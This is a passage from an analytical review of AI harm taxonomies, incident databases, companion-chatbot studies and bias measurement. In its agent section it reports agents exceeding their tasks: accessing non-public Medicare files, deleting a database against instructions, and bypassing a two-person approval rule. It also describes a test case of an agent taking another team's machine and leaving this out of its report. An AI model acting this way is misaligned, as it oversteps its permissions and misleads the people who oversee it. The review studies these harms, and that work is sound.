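The counts for the four stages add up to 540, more than the number of incidents, because one incident could involve failures at several stages. The Colorado case, for example, counts under both use and development. Within a stage, the counts for the failure modes add up to slightly more than the stage's total, presumably because an incident with two failures at that stage counts only once toward the total.

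Malicious use occurred in 40% of incidents. Most of these involved deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images or recordings of real people. Criminals impersonated executives to obtain money, political operators faked statements by politicians, and people made pornographic images of others without their knowledge. When the researchers could identify the tool used to make the pornographic images, it was based on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. "Undisclosed or unwelcome use" covers cases where people expected human work, as when a student hands in an AI-written essay or a publisher uses an AI-generated book cover.

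### Third parties or users?

Most of the 499 incidents harmed third parties. Incidents categorised as autonomy harms, almost all of them impersonation or the unauthorised use of someone's work or likeness, affected third parties in all but one case. Only reputational harms fell mainly on the people who used or made the system. When those people were harmed, the most common failure was hallucination.

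Li and colleagues conclude that people who choose to use generative AI get the benefits at little risk to themselves, while others bear most of the harm. They infer that developers have too little incentive to protect third parties unless an outside body creates one. The argument is convincing for deepfakes, since the person in the picture gains nothing from the tool. But it goes beyond the evidence as a general claim about generative AI, because the team counted harms and did not measure benefits. Someone harmed by one AI product may also gain from another.

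An earlier study, *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2024), had found the opposite. According to Li and colleagues, Julia De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify 639 reports of incidents involving all kinds of AI. The great majority of these incidents harmed the individual interacting with the system, and most of the harms were not malicious. The two studies agreed on some points, including that harms to autonomy were the most common.

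One explanation is that the technology has changed. A résumé ranker can treat an applicant unfairly, but it can't be used to imitate the applicant's voice. Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024), in *Not My Voice!*, provide some support for this explanation. They examined 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023 involving speech generators and distinguished four ways these programs can affect someone. A person can be the subject of synthetic speech, interact with it, suffer because of it, or be excluded from it. Most of the specific harms they identified fall on the third group, often on people who never used the program.

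Their most complicated case is "swatting", in which an anonymous caller uses a synthetic voice to report a bomb or a crime so that armed police will raid a school, hospital or home. The police interact with the voice and are deceived by it, but they also carry out the raid, so they are both affected and partly responsible. The people inside the building never hear the voice, yet they may suffer injury, distress or damage to their property. If swatting happens often, police busy with false alarms are less available to everyone else. A scheme with only two categories of affected party, "user" and "third party", would leave somebody out.

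However, Hutiri and colleagues drew partly on the same databases as Li and colleagues, so some incidents may appear in both studies. Speech generators are also a special case, because anyone whose voice a criminal copies is almost certainly a third party. The contrast may really be between systems that imitate people and systems that converse with them. Among the 499 incidents, hallucination was a prevalent failure for systems that produced text, while malicious use was the most common failure for images, video, audio and combinations of these. Many voice cloners and face-swapping apps have a single purpose, so incidents involving them provide limited evidence about general-purpose models.

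Much of the difference could also come from how researchers choose and code incidents. RealHarm, a collection compiled by the AI-testing company Giskard, includes only incidents that damaged the organisation deploying the AI system, so deployers are among the victims in every case. Most of the Reddit posts that Rowe and colleagues collected were about harm to the writer. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) covers only AI used for tasks at work. It analyses 1,524 reports covering 171 tasks and, as its title suggests, focuses on small design errors rather than on criminals.

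Classifying who was harmed is also harder than classifying what happened. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) had two language models classify incidents independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk, but only 0.76 to 0.83 for who was harmed and 0.73 to 0.80 for whether the harm arose from the system's capabilities, its interaction with people or its wider effects. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) warns that language models sometimes invent details when they classify incident reports. Velázquez and colleagues relied on such models, whereas Li and colleagues classified incidents themselves. Some people are hard to classify by any method. For example, it isn't obvious whether a job applicant who uploads a file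 to an employer's website is interacting with the software that scores it.

Deepfakes probably explain part of the contrast, since they give criminals an easy way to harm strangers. The size of the contrast is much less certain. Measuring it would require using one scheme to code incidents from the same years involving older and generative systems. Allmendinger and colleagues came close by coding 9,001 incidents of all kinds from 2016 to 2026, but their labels for who was harmed (individuals, groups, organisations, society and nature) don't separate users from third parties.

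### Twelve categories into five

The next table compares the 12 categories with Shelby and colleagues' five. The author matched the two sets, and neither team proposed the matching. The counts add up to 802 because each incident could have two harms.

| Category in the incident study | Count | Most common harms | Nearest category in Shelby and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | Impersonation; loss of intellectual property or personality rights | Interpersonal; partly allocative |
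| Political and economic | 106 | Political manipulation | Societal |
| Informational | 84 | Spreading false beliefs | Societal |
| Societal and cultural | 80 | Overburdened ecosystems; breaches of norms | Societal |
| Reputational | 80 | Loss of confidence or trust; defamation | Interpersonal, if the victim is a person |
| Representation and toxicity | 71 | Toxic content; stereotyping | Representational; partly quality-of-service |
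| Psychological | 69 | Sexualisation; harassment | Interpersonal |
| Financial and business | 62 | Loss of money or earnings | Allocative, in some cases |
| Privacy and security | 47 | Cyberattacks; exclusion (people get no say in how others use their data) | Interpersonal |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | Erosion of due process | Societal |
| Physical | 9 | Loss of life | Interpersonal |
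| Environmental | 2 | Pollution; energy use | Societal |

If we assign each category entirely to the first heading in its row, interpersonal harms account for 48% of the recorded harms and societal harms for 36%. Most incidents therefore fit the older list, but the two headings used most are the ones for which Shelby and colleagues found the least settled vocabulary.

Financial losses fit the categories worst. Shelby and colleagues reserve allocative harm for historically marginalised groups, whereas a deepfake scam can cost anyone money. In one incident from Li and Bickersteth, two men in China used doctored videos to fool the tax authority's face recognition, then issued fake invoices and defrauded it of 500 million yuan (about $76 million). A tax authority is not a marginalised group and has no "lived experiences", although taxpayers ultimately lose out. The five categories also leave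 out the damage to a company's reputation when its chatbot embarrasses it, because they cover harm to people and societies.

Defining harm as a lived experience also causes difficulty in cases involving the dead. Hutiri and colleagues describe incidents in which people used synthetic voices to make the dead "speak", including videos in which murdered children narrated their own deaths. They think this violates the dead person's right to self-determination. Under the definition used by Shelby and colleagues, only the living can be harmed, so their taxonomy could cover the families' distress but not a wrong to the children.

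The magazine editors are also hard to classify. AI has given them more work, but "increased labour" in the older list applies only to people whom a product serves badly because of who they are. The editors did not choose the product, and it probably worked as the people submitting stories wanted. "Societal harm" is the closest heading, though a new writer who can no longer submit a story has also lost an opportunity.

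Quality-of-service harm is almost absent from the reported incidents. The only entry that clearly resembles it, "unfair capability distribution", appears ten times. AI products may still work better for some people than for others, since incident reports can miss this kind of harm. Koenecke and colleagues found the gap in speech recognition by comparing thousands of clips, and a single bad transcript would not have made the news.

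Allmendinger and colleagues applied some of the older categories to real incidents. They matched 1,901 incidents with risks that companies had disclosed to American investors, and borrowed the terms "representational" and "social system" harm from Shelby and colleagues for two groups of 203 and 169 incidents. For a much larger group of 796 incidents (42%), in which systems failed, made errors or came under attack, they needed Raji and colleagues' list, which deals with products that do not work.

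### What developers and researchers expect

Gaps in a taxonomy may not matter much if the people who build and study models already anticipate the harms that occur. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined this using 461,181 model cards, documents that describe a model and its limitations, from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 14% of the cards had a section on risks, and most of those sections just repeated the template's request for information. The rest mentioned 37,401 risks, including repeats, which the researchers condensed to 2,863 for their catalogue.

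They used a language model to sort the developers' risks into the seven domains of the MIT risk repository. They compared the result with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database and with an earlier version of the repository, which they used to represent researchers. The researchers' figure in the first row of the table is what remains after subtracting the other five figures.

| Domain | Risks named by developers | Risks named by researchers | Recorded incidents |
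|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus system safety and failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers write mostly about bias and technical faults, which do account for half of the incidents. They seldom mention malicious use, and when they do describe something relevant, it may be hard to recognise. One card for a text-to-video model lists the risk "outputs realistic faces". The incident database shows what such an ability can lead to, describing deepfake videos that were used to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The card names the hazard but does not identify this harm or who might lose money. Wang, Selbst and colleagues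 expect this difficulty when somebody assesses a model apart from its uses.

Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers neglect malicious use and misinformation. The evidence that developers neglect malicious use is strong. It is weaker for researchers, whose 17% share for malicious use is not far below its 22% share of incidents. The columns also count different things. Developers often copy risk sections from other cards, and the comparison includes those copies, so a single popular warning can count many times. Because each column adds up to 100%, researchers who write more about inequality will seem to care less about fraud even if they write just as much about fraud as before.

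### What news reports leave out

Another weakness of the comparison is that recorded incidents depend heavily on what journalists learn and choose to cover, so they may not fairly represent what goes wrong. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found insufficient reporting by both developers and users of AI. In the data from Allmendinger and colleagues, the company responsible reported only 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents. They add that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking organisations.

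Li and colleagues suspect that celebrity deepfakes are overreported because they make good stories. Problems that a company discovers while cleaning its data or testing its safeguards may never become public, and employees who use AI against the rules have a reason to hide it. These reporting biases probably raise the share of malicious use in the study's central result and lower the share of failures in design and development. The database's purpose may have the opposite effect. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the AI Incident Database is aimed at product managers, risk officers and engineers, which encourages an emphasis on technical causes.

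The choice of database also matters. Li and colleagues left out the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor because software selects its entries and its definition of an incident is broader. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor retrieves news events tagged with AI-related terms and uses language models to classify them. Allmendinger and colleagues included the monitor after screening out reports in which no harm had occurred, and it supplied 6,129 of their 9,001 incidents. The mix of incidents also changes over time. According to Time, reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of harm from people's interactions with AI rose.

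Slow harms are the most serious omission. Both databases behind the 499 incidents define an incident as a single event, and the AIAAIC Repository also requires it to be sudden. A worker whose skills decline over five years has no such event to report. Job loss, over-reliance and addiction each appear only once among the 802 recorded harms, although Reddit users complained about addiction and over-reliance often enough that the subject has its own sub-category. Rao and colleagues similarly regard researchers' attention to inequality and the environment as foresight, because such harms are slow to appear.

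A record that included slow harms might also show far more harm to users of generative AI. Li and colleagues point out that declining critical thinking, addiction and isolation may fall mainly on these users.

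## Do harms from long conversations and autonomous agents fit?

Isolation, addiction and false beliefs can grow over months of conversation in which no single message looks harmful. An AI agent, by contrast, may finish an irreversible action before its user knows it has started. Both are hard cases for categories drawn mostly from systems that make one decision or produce one output at a time.

### How AI companions misbehave

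An AI companion is a chatbot that acts as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied one called Replika. They downloaded six years of public posts, up to March 2023, from the app's largest Reddit forum, where users share screenshots of their chats. This gave them 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users. Two researchers sorted 2,000 excerpts by hand, and OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the rest.

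The researchers began with headings from existing harm taxonomies, including emotional, interpersonal and representational harm, loss of agency, and financial loss. These described outcomes and did not cover manipulation, sexual harassment or infidelity. The team therefore classified the chatbot's behaviour instead, borrowing terms from research on human relationships. The new list had 13 behaviours in six categories.

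| Category | Share of harmful cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34% | Sexual advances continue after the user says stop |
| Relational transgression (disregard, control, manipulation, infidelity) | 26% | A user mentions a bullied daughter, and the reply changes the subject |
| False or misleading information | 19% | A claim that the French Open is a golf tournament |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9% | An insult to the user |
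| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7% | An encouraging reply to a user who plans to die |
| Privacy violations | 4% | Apparent knowledge of clothes the user never described |

GPT-4o classified 29% of the excerpts as containing harmful behaviour. The researchers found such behaviour in only 23% of the random sample they read themselves, so GPT-4o probably applied the definitions too broadly. Neither figure measures how often Replika behaves harmfully, because users choose which chats to post and some deliberately provoke harmful replies. The researchers also counted behaviour that could cause harm even if the user showed no distress.

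They also classified the chatbot's role by who started each harmful exchange and whether the chatbot took a direct part. A chatbot that insults someone unprompted is a "perpetrator", and one that brings up drugs and encourages the user to take them is an "instigator". If the user starts the exchange, the chatbot is a "facilitator" when it helps and an "enabler" when it only approves or fails to object. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, since a filter for dangerous user requests would not catch an unprompted insult. But the names imply that the software is to blame, although only the company can change it.

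### Effects that build up over months

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. The second survey could show how users changed over the year, which screenshots can't. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and they later sought more companionship from chatbots and confided in them more. Sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being and less time with other people in person.

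The link between use and well-being through in-person contact is estimated by multiplying two numbers. At the second survey, people whose use was one standard deviation more intense spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. Each additional standard deviation of time with others was associated with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher.

0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being

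The researchers conclude that reduced contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and well-being. This conclusion is stronger than their results support. The association that remained after they accounted for contact was 0.06, three times as large as the part contact explained, although too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They also measured contact only at the second survey, alongside well-being, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others and turned to chatbots. In addition, 63% of the original participants did not return for that survey.

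The experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) gives better evidence about cause. It compared AI that sought a relationship with its users to AI that avoided one. It found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers treat this as a sign of growing dependency, but it is not a clinical diagnosis. Relationship-seeking AI produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people exposed to it, or one for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional and personal. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) measures emotional dependence more directly, by asking how distressed people feel when separated from a chatbot and how much they think they need it.

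The most serious reports concern delusions. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) describes AI-associated psychosis as psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen alongside intensive or prolonged use of generative AI. Researchers suspect that sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree, contributes by confirming false beliefs. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 560,000 ChatGPT users a week, or 0.07%, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 1.2 million had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Many of these people may have been ill already, so the figures don't measure harm from ChatGPT.

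Case collections provide more detail about fewer people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports from users and people who knew them, and classifies 102 of them as involving delusions. Both collections include only people who had something to report, so neither can show how common these problems are.

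Users can also grieve when a company withdraws a chatbot they are attached to. In Rowe and colleagues' Reddit data, posts about this grief peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently.

### What the interpersonal category leaves out

All these effects fit Shelby and colleagues' interpersonal category. Dependence is a loss of agency, much like their example of a feed that gradually draws someone towards disordered eating. Loneliness, delusions and grief are forms of diminished health and well-being. But a record with only these headings would show that a user became unhappy or lost control, and omit most of what a developer would need to know.

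Applying Shelby and colleagues' framework to a companion chatbot would omit the chatbot's place in the relationship. In their example of the controlling partner, one person used a car's app to hurt another, and the company could help by removing the partner's access. A companion chatbot's user has a relationship with the product itself, so removing access may cause the grief that a regulator is trying to prevent. A regulator who knew this might require advance notice and a gradual withdrawal.

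An incident report would also omit how the harm built up. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his colleagues are plotting against him. After two hundred or so sympathetic replies, he is certain of the plot and resigns. The report would record that he left his job and when. An investigator who read only the last conversation might find only that the chatbot helped him write a polite letter. The harm came from the sequence of replies, so a test that scores one reply at a time would probably miss it.

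Zhang, Li and colleagues propose a new type, "relational harm", which covers damage to a person's existing relationships and to their ability to form relationships. The first already belongs under interpersonal harm, but the second is a better candidate for a new entry. A teenager who mostly talks to a chatbot that agrees with everything may get little practice at settling arguments, and the "deskilling" in Shelby and colleagues' list concerns work. However, Zhang, Li and colleagues did not measure any such loss of ability, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured time spent with people, not the ability to form relationships. The entry is worth adding as a possible harm to look for, but there is little evidence yet that AI companions cause it.

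### When an agent exceeds its task

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent working on a health research task accessed data on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quoted him as saying that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and texts to describe delays and worries in Canberra. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that Albanese called the direct effects minor but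 the incident "completely unacceptable".

Shelby and colleagues' categories can cover only the first half of that judgement. If the files had described patients, the breach would be a privacy violation. If Australians came to trust Medicare less, it might be a political and civic harm. If neither happened, no category applies, even though the agent opened files that the government had not made public. People usually think it is wrong to enter a locked office even if the intruder takes nothing, and they would want a record of the entry because the next intruder might take something.

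Defenders of the taxonomy can reply that it is meant to list effects, not acts. That is a good reason not to call unauthorised access a harm in itself, but somebody still has to record it somewhere. "Technology-facilitated violence" does not fit because it involves a person who intends harm, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI told the agent to break in.

Two earlier cases had clearer effects. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's working database in July 2025, despite instructions to change nothing. The founder learned of the deletion only afterwards. The same year, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access while fixing a bug and bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, affecting people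 who had never used the agent. A list of effects would include the lost data and the interrupted service, but the same list could describe a careless engineer's mistakes.

### AgentDoG2's separate list of consequences

*AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, provides a taxonomy for judging what an agent did over a long task, with separate lists of 18 sources of risk, 21 failure modes and 11 real-world harms. In one test case, an agent needs a computer that another team is using. It stops the other team's work and leaves this out of its final report. The source of risk is competition for a shared machine. The failure modes are taking the machine without permission and giving a misleading report. The harms are the other team's lost work and a breach of the rules on accountability.

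The last column of the next table is an approximate match that neither team proposed.

| Harm in AgentDoG2 | What counts as evidence | Nearest heading in Shelby and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and confidentiality | Unauthorised access to protected information about people or organisations | Privacy violations, for people |
| Financial and economic | A verifiable loss, charge or liability | Economic loss, for marginalised groups |
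| Security and system integrity | Weakened permissions or corrupted data | None, unless somebody suffers as a result |
| Physical and health | Verifiable harm to health, safety or physical surroundings | Diminished health and well-being |
| Psychological and emotional | Documented distress or loss of dignity in an identifiable person | Diminished health and well-being |
| Reputational and interpersonal | A change in how relevant people judge or treat someone | Interpersonal |
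| Information ecosystem and society | False content that spreads and makes public information worse | Information harms |
| Public services and resources | Obstruction of normal public access | Societal |
| Fairness, equity and allocation | An actual allocation that breaks an explicit fairness rule | Allocative |
| Function and opportunity | Loss of legitimate work or a concrete opportunity | Opportunity loss, in some cases |
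| Compliance, law and auditability | A breached duty or lost audit records | None |

Most of the 11 harms have a counterpart in the older list. The main additions cover harms to organisations and computer systems, which have no lived experiences. The Medicare files would probably fall under privacy and confidentiality even if they named no patients, and the agent's conduct would go in the separate list of failure modes, perhaps as "action scope overreach".

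AgentDoG2 also records separately whether an action went ahead and whether harm followed. For example, if a safeguard stops an unauthorised payment, the agent has failed but nobody has lost money. An annotator can mark harm as absent, potential, an actual exposure to danger, realised, or unknown.

The scheme has no heading for representational harm, so if an agent summarised mothers' career breaks as a lack of ambition, annotators might record no harm until someone lost a job or showed documented distress. Its annotation rules don't cover how long a harm lasted or whether anyone could undo it. The 1,000 test cases are artificial and average about 49 uses of software tools each. Annotators can read every step, but investigators of real incidents rarely have such a complete record.

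### New categories or new fields?

Experience with agents so far suggests that harm categories need only occasional additions. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) added one category, for compliance, law and auditability, to its existing list of harms to cover an agent called OpenClaw. Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied 695 incidents and found 12 ways in which interaction between people and agents breaks down. One is "boundary violation", where an agent does more than its user understood it could. All 12 occurred both when users took part in each step and when agents worked largely alone. Greater autonomy changed how far the damage spread and whether anyone could reverse it. When the researchers checked 280 records that their search had passed over, they found 23 more relevant incidents, none of which needed a new category.

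These findings support keeping the harm categories and adding three fields to each record: how long the harm took to develop and how long it lasted, who or what took the decisive action, and whether anyone could undo the result. The entries in the next table are illustrative judgements.

| Case | Harm | Duration | Who acted | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer friends after long use of a companion | Interpersonal | Months or years | The user, with a product designed to keep people engaged | Partly, if the friendships survive |
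| Grief over GPT-4o | Interpersonal | Sudden loss after a long attachment | OpenAI | Yes; OpenAI briefly restored the model in 2025 |
| Deleted database | Possibly economic loss | Complete before the founder knew | The agent, against instructions | Only with a backup |
| Cloud outage | Loss of service to third parties | About 13 hours | The agent, with an engineer's access | The service, but not the lost time |
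| Medicare files | Privacy, if the files concerned people | Access in June, public in September | The agent, on a research task | No, although OpenAI could delete any copies |

The first two rows have the same harm category but need different responses. A company can prevent sudden grief by giving notice before it retires a model, while reducing slow isolation would require changing how the product behaves every day. For agents, a developer can use the reversibility field to decide when to require approval, such as before a deletion but perhaps not before a draft. The actor field should also name the organisation that gave the agent access. Otherwise a company could record only the agent as the cause and investigate no further.

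*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows that extra fields are workable. Its public catalogue of 487 records includes fields for who or what acted, how the event came to light and whether anyone suffered a real consequence. The last field matters a great deal because calling every record an "incident" would mix warnings with actual harm. Of the 285 records from reported vulnerabilities or research demonstrations, only five involved actual harm, compared with 179 of the 202 from attacks or failures in use.

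The same catalogue shows how hard the fields are to fill in. The researchers marked the AI's role as debatable in 113 records, nearly a quarter of the total, and left financial losses out of their analysis because too few sources reported them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues could distinguish only low from high autonomy, since reports seldom describe what an agent had permission to do. Duration is also hard to record, as only 86 of the 185 reports about delusions and other harms from chatbots gave a month in which the harm began. An investigator should therefore be able to enter "unknown", as Kumar and colleagues allow, instead of guessing.

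A duration field also can't help with the slow harms that incident databases miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, warns that such reports also underrepresent harms that are private or so common that they seem normal. To find these cases, researchers need to ask the same people again after months or years, including those who have stopped using the product.

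## Can the named harms be measured in a general-purpose model?

Following up with the same people months later is slow and expensive, and nobody can do it before a product has users. Until then, a developer can examine only the model and its test outputs. How much those tests can reveal depends on how the tester defines harm. Representational harm is a useful example because researchers named it early and wrote many tests for it, but still disagree about what it includes.

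### From a named harm to a number

Political scientists put numbers on things that nobody can observe directly, such as how democratic a country is. In *Position* (2025), Wallach, Desai and colleagues argue that people who evaluate generative AI should borrow their methods. The paper's main example is text that demeans social groups, which takes four steps to measure:

1. **Define the concept.** "Demeaning" has many meanings, so the researchers choose one and decide which groups to include, perhaps women, people over 40 and disabled people. They then look for observable signs, such as sentences that compare a group to animals or to a disease.
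2. **Build the test.** They decide who will count these signs. Linguists know the patterns, members of the groups know what it is like to be the target, and crowdworkers are cheapest. Whoever does it needs instructions with examples and counterexamples.
3. **Apply it.** They decide which outputs the result should describe, draw a sample of them and add up the counts. An output that compares women to animals twice and older people to furniture once scores 3.
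4. **Check that the number reflects the concept.** There is no agreed list of right answers to compare it with, so they need several kinds of evidence.

A colleague might notice that the list of signs leaves out slurs. A disabled person might point out that it also leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational", which sounds kind but reduces them to their disability. The researchers can also compare their scores with those from other tests. The scores should be similar to those from another test of demeaning text and differ from those from a test of general hostility. If users often complain about demeaning text, higher scores should coincide with more complaints. Wallach and colleagues also want researchers to consider how people will use the scores. A company that used them to suppress demeaning text might block a disabled person who wanted help writing about their own life.

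Many published tests don't clearly define what they measure. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* explains that stereotype benchmarks dominate the evaluation of representational bias because they offer standard methods and results for comparison. Two of the best known, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, rely on crowdworkers but define a stereotype only in general terms. The workers had to decide for themselves, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group could be a stereotype. If they decided differently, the final score mixes several concepts.

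The problem extends beyond stereotypes. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. They found recurring faults in definitions, tasks and scoring that weakened the conclusions people drew from the benchmarks. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports substantial disagreement among safety benchmarks. According to *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), bias tests also disagree with one another and with harms in actual use. One reason may be that many use artificial sentence pairs. The study found that bias was perfectly detectable in such pairs, with a score of 1.0 (0.5 is chance), but the score fell to between 0.55 and 0.75 on realistic text.

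### What a sentence does and what happens afterwards

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, offer a more careful definition. They start from the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that people do things by speaking. "Can you pass the salt?" consists of certain words in a certain order, and its purpose is to make a request. It may also have effects, but it is a request whether the listener passes the salt, passes the pepper by mistake or ignores the speaker.

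If a chatbot writes "Women are terrible at math", a tester can identify the sentence as stereotyping from the text alone, because it describes women as alike and as different from other people, and implies that being bad at math is part of being a woman. But someone would have to study readers to learn whether the sentence had any effect, such as leading a girl to give up math, or whether anyone read it at all.

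Corvi and colleagues define a sentence's purpose as what a human reader would take it to be, and don't claim that chatbots have intentions. Judging purpose still requires more than searching for words, since "It is a myth that women are terrible at math" contains the entire stereotype but contradicts it.

Corvi and colleagues distinguish stereotyping from demeaning, which marks a group as different and lowers its status without treating the trait as a sign of membership, and from erasing, which denies socially important differences. They divide these acts into 36 patterns, such as telling a group how it should behave or advocating that others treat its members like children. They expect the patterns to reduce disagreement among annotators, but they have not shown this. In FairPrism, a collection of 5,000 prompts and AI-generated responses, annotators often disagreed about "Keep your daughters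 locked up!", perhaps because the guidelines dealt mainly with descriptions and this is a command. One of the 36 patterns covers it.

Corvi and colleagues' definition of stereotyping also changes the count. FairPrism treats "Sally is terrible at math" as somewhat stereotyping. Corvi and colleagues exclude it because it is about one individual, who might really be bad at maths. If a model's answers included two sentences about women in general and eight about individual women, like the one about Sally, FairPrism's definition would give a count of ten and the newer one a count of two. The stricter count could miss a real pattern, though. If the model wrote that Sally was bad at maths and that Tom, in an otherwise identical story, was good at it, only comparing the stories would show the problem. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework focuses on particular utterances and would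 need adapting to cover patterns across many outputs.

They define representational harm as an effect, the "entrenchment" of a harmful social hierarchy, and hold that it happens as soon as the system produces the sentence. On this definition, a test of outputs can detect the harm as well as the act of stereotyping. But the definition assumes an effect that researchers might otherwise have to establish by studying people. It also fits poorly with their view that a chatbot's sentences get their meaning from how a human reader understands them, because a sentence in a log file that nobody opens has no reader. Under Shelby and colleagues' definition, which requires a lived experience, that sentence would be a hazard rather than a harm. It seems safer to say that output tests count acts of stereotyping and to leave open how those acts affected anyone.

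Such tests clearly cannot measure some effects. For example, people who see their group insulted may withdraw from public debate. Corvi and colleagues think the best way to measure this is probably to observe people's behaviour over time under different experimental conditions.

### Where researchers take their measurements

In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 articles and sorted them into the five harm categories that Shelby and Rismani had helped develop.

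| Category | Measures | What they typically record | Notable gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 231 | Privacy protection; users' reliance on a system and sense of control | Technology-facilitated violence |
| Societal | 205 | How well people can understand a system; energy use and emissions | Cultural, political and civic, and socio-economic harms |
| Allocative | 198 | Differences between groups in decisions and errors | Few measures of how people use the output |
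| Representational | 104 | How a dataset, model or output portrays groups | No measures of how people use the output |
| Quality-of-service | 53 | Differences in performance between groups | Few measures of how people use the output |

Most of the measures apply to a model or its output. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. The measurements can still be useful, since a biased model is a hazard worth knowing about, but nobody in this literature had shown how much harm follows from a given score. Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, so a developer would often not know which scores should cause concern.

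The main database search covered articles up to August 2023, before most research on general-purpose models. Later studies may have made the missing connection, but the dominant stereotype tests described above come from the period the search covered.

### Why practitioners often can't use published tests

Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people whose jobs included evaluating products built on language models. They worked at technology companies, AI start-ups, other large firms and a non-profit. Most knew of several published tests and wanted to use them, but no more than two of the 12 used any one test.

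All 12 interviewees had rejected tests that were not specific enough to their product. One had to write new tests for a workplace assistant because the available ones resembled casual chat. Another doubted that a general list of racial stereotypes would match those a particular system might produce. Almost all also questioned whether the tests measured what they were supposed to. One examined a dataset meant to find gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that many of its examples merely contained words about gender. Others found examples with obviously wrong labels, which made them distrust the rest.

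A good test can become useless once it is public, because a model may do well only by having seen the questions in training. Developers seldom disclose their training data, so this is hard to check. Six of the 12 interviewees were uncomfortable using public benchmarks for this reason, according to *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier account of the same interviews. Some used the published questions only as inspiration for private ones.

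Interviewees also struggled to act on the results. One asked of a bias score, "when will this number become problematic?" Others gave low priority to measuring harms they had no idea how to fix. This is understandable when time is limited, but it means a company is least likely to have figures for the harms with no known remedy.

Some obstacles were unrelated to the quality of the tests. Contracts prevented one company from sending customers' data to outside tools, and licences ruled out some datasets. One start-up wanted about 30 cases that a product must always pass, but nobody knew how to choose them from a large benchmark. Two interviewees felt less commercial pressure to measure representational harm than other harms. Some interviewees said their colleagues saw no point in checking because they thought current models were very unlikely to insult anyone outright. Teams that reason this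 way would miss stereotypes that are subtler than insults.

These interviews can't show how common the problems are. The researchers sent unsolicited emails to 73 practitioners and interviewed only one of them. They recruited the other participants through contacts, social media and referrals. People who had struggled with the tests may have been more willing to talk. The interviews also date from mid-2024, so some of the complaints may concern tests that researchers have since replaced.

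### What developers and outside evaluators report

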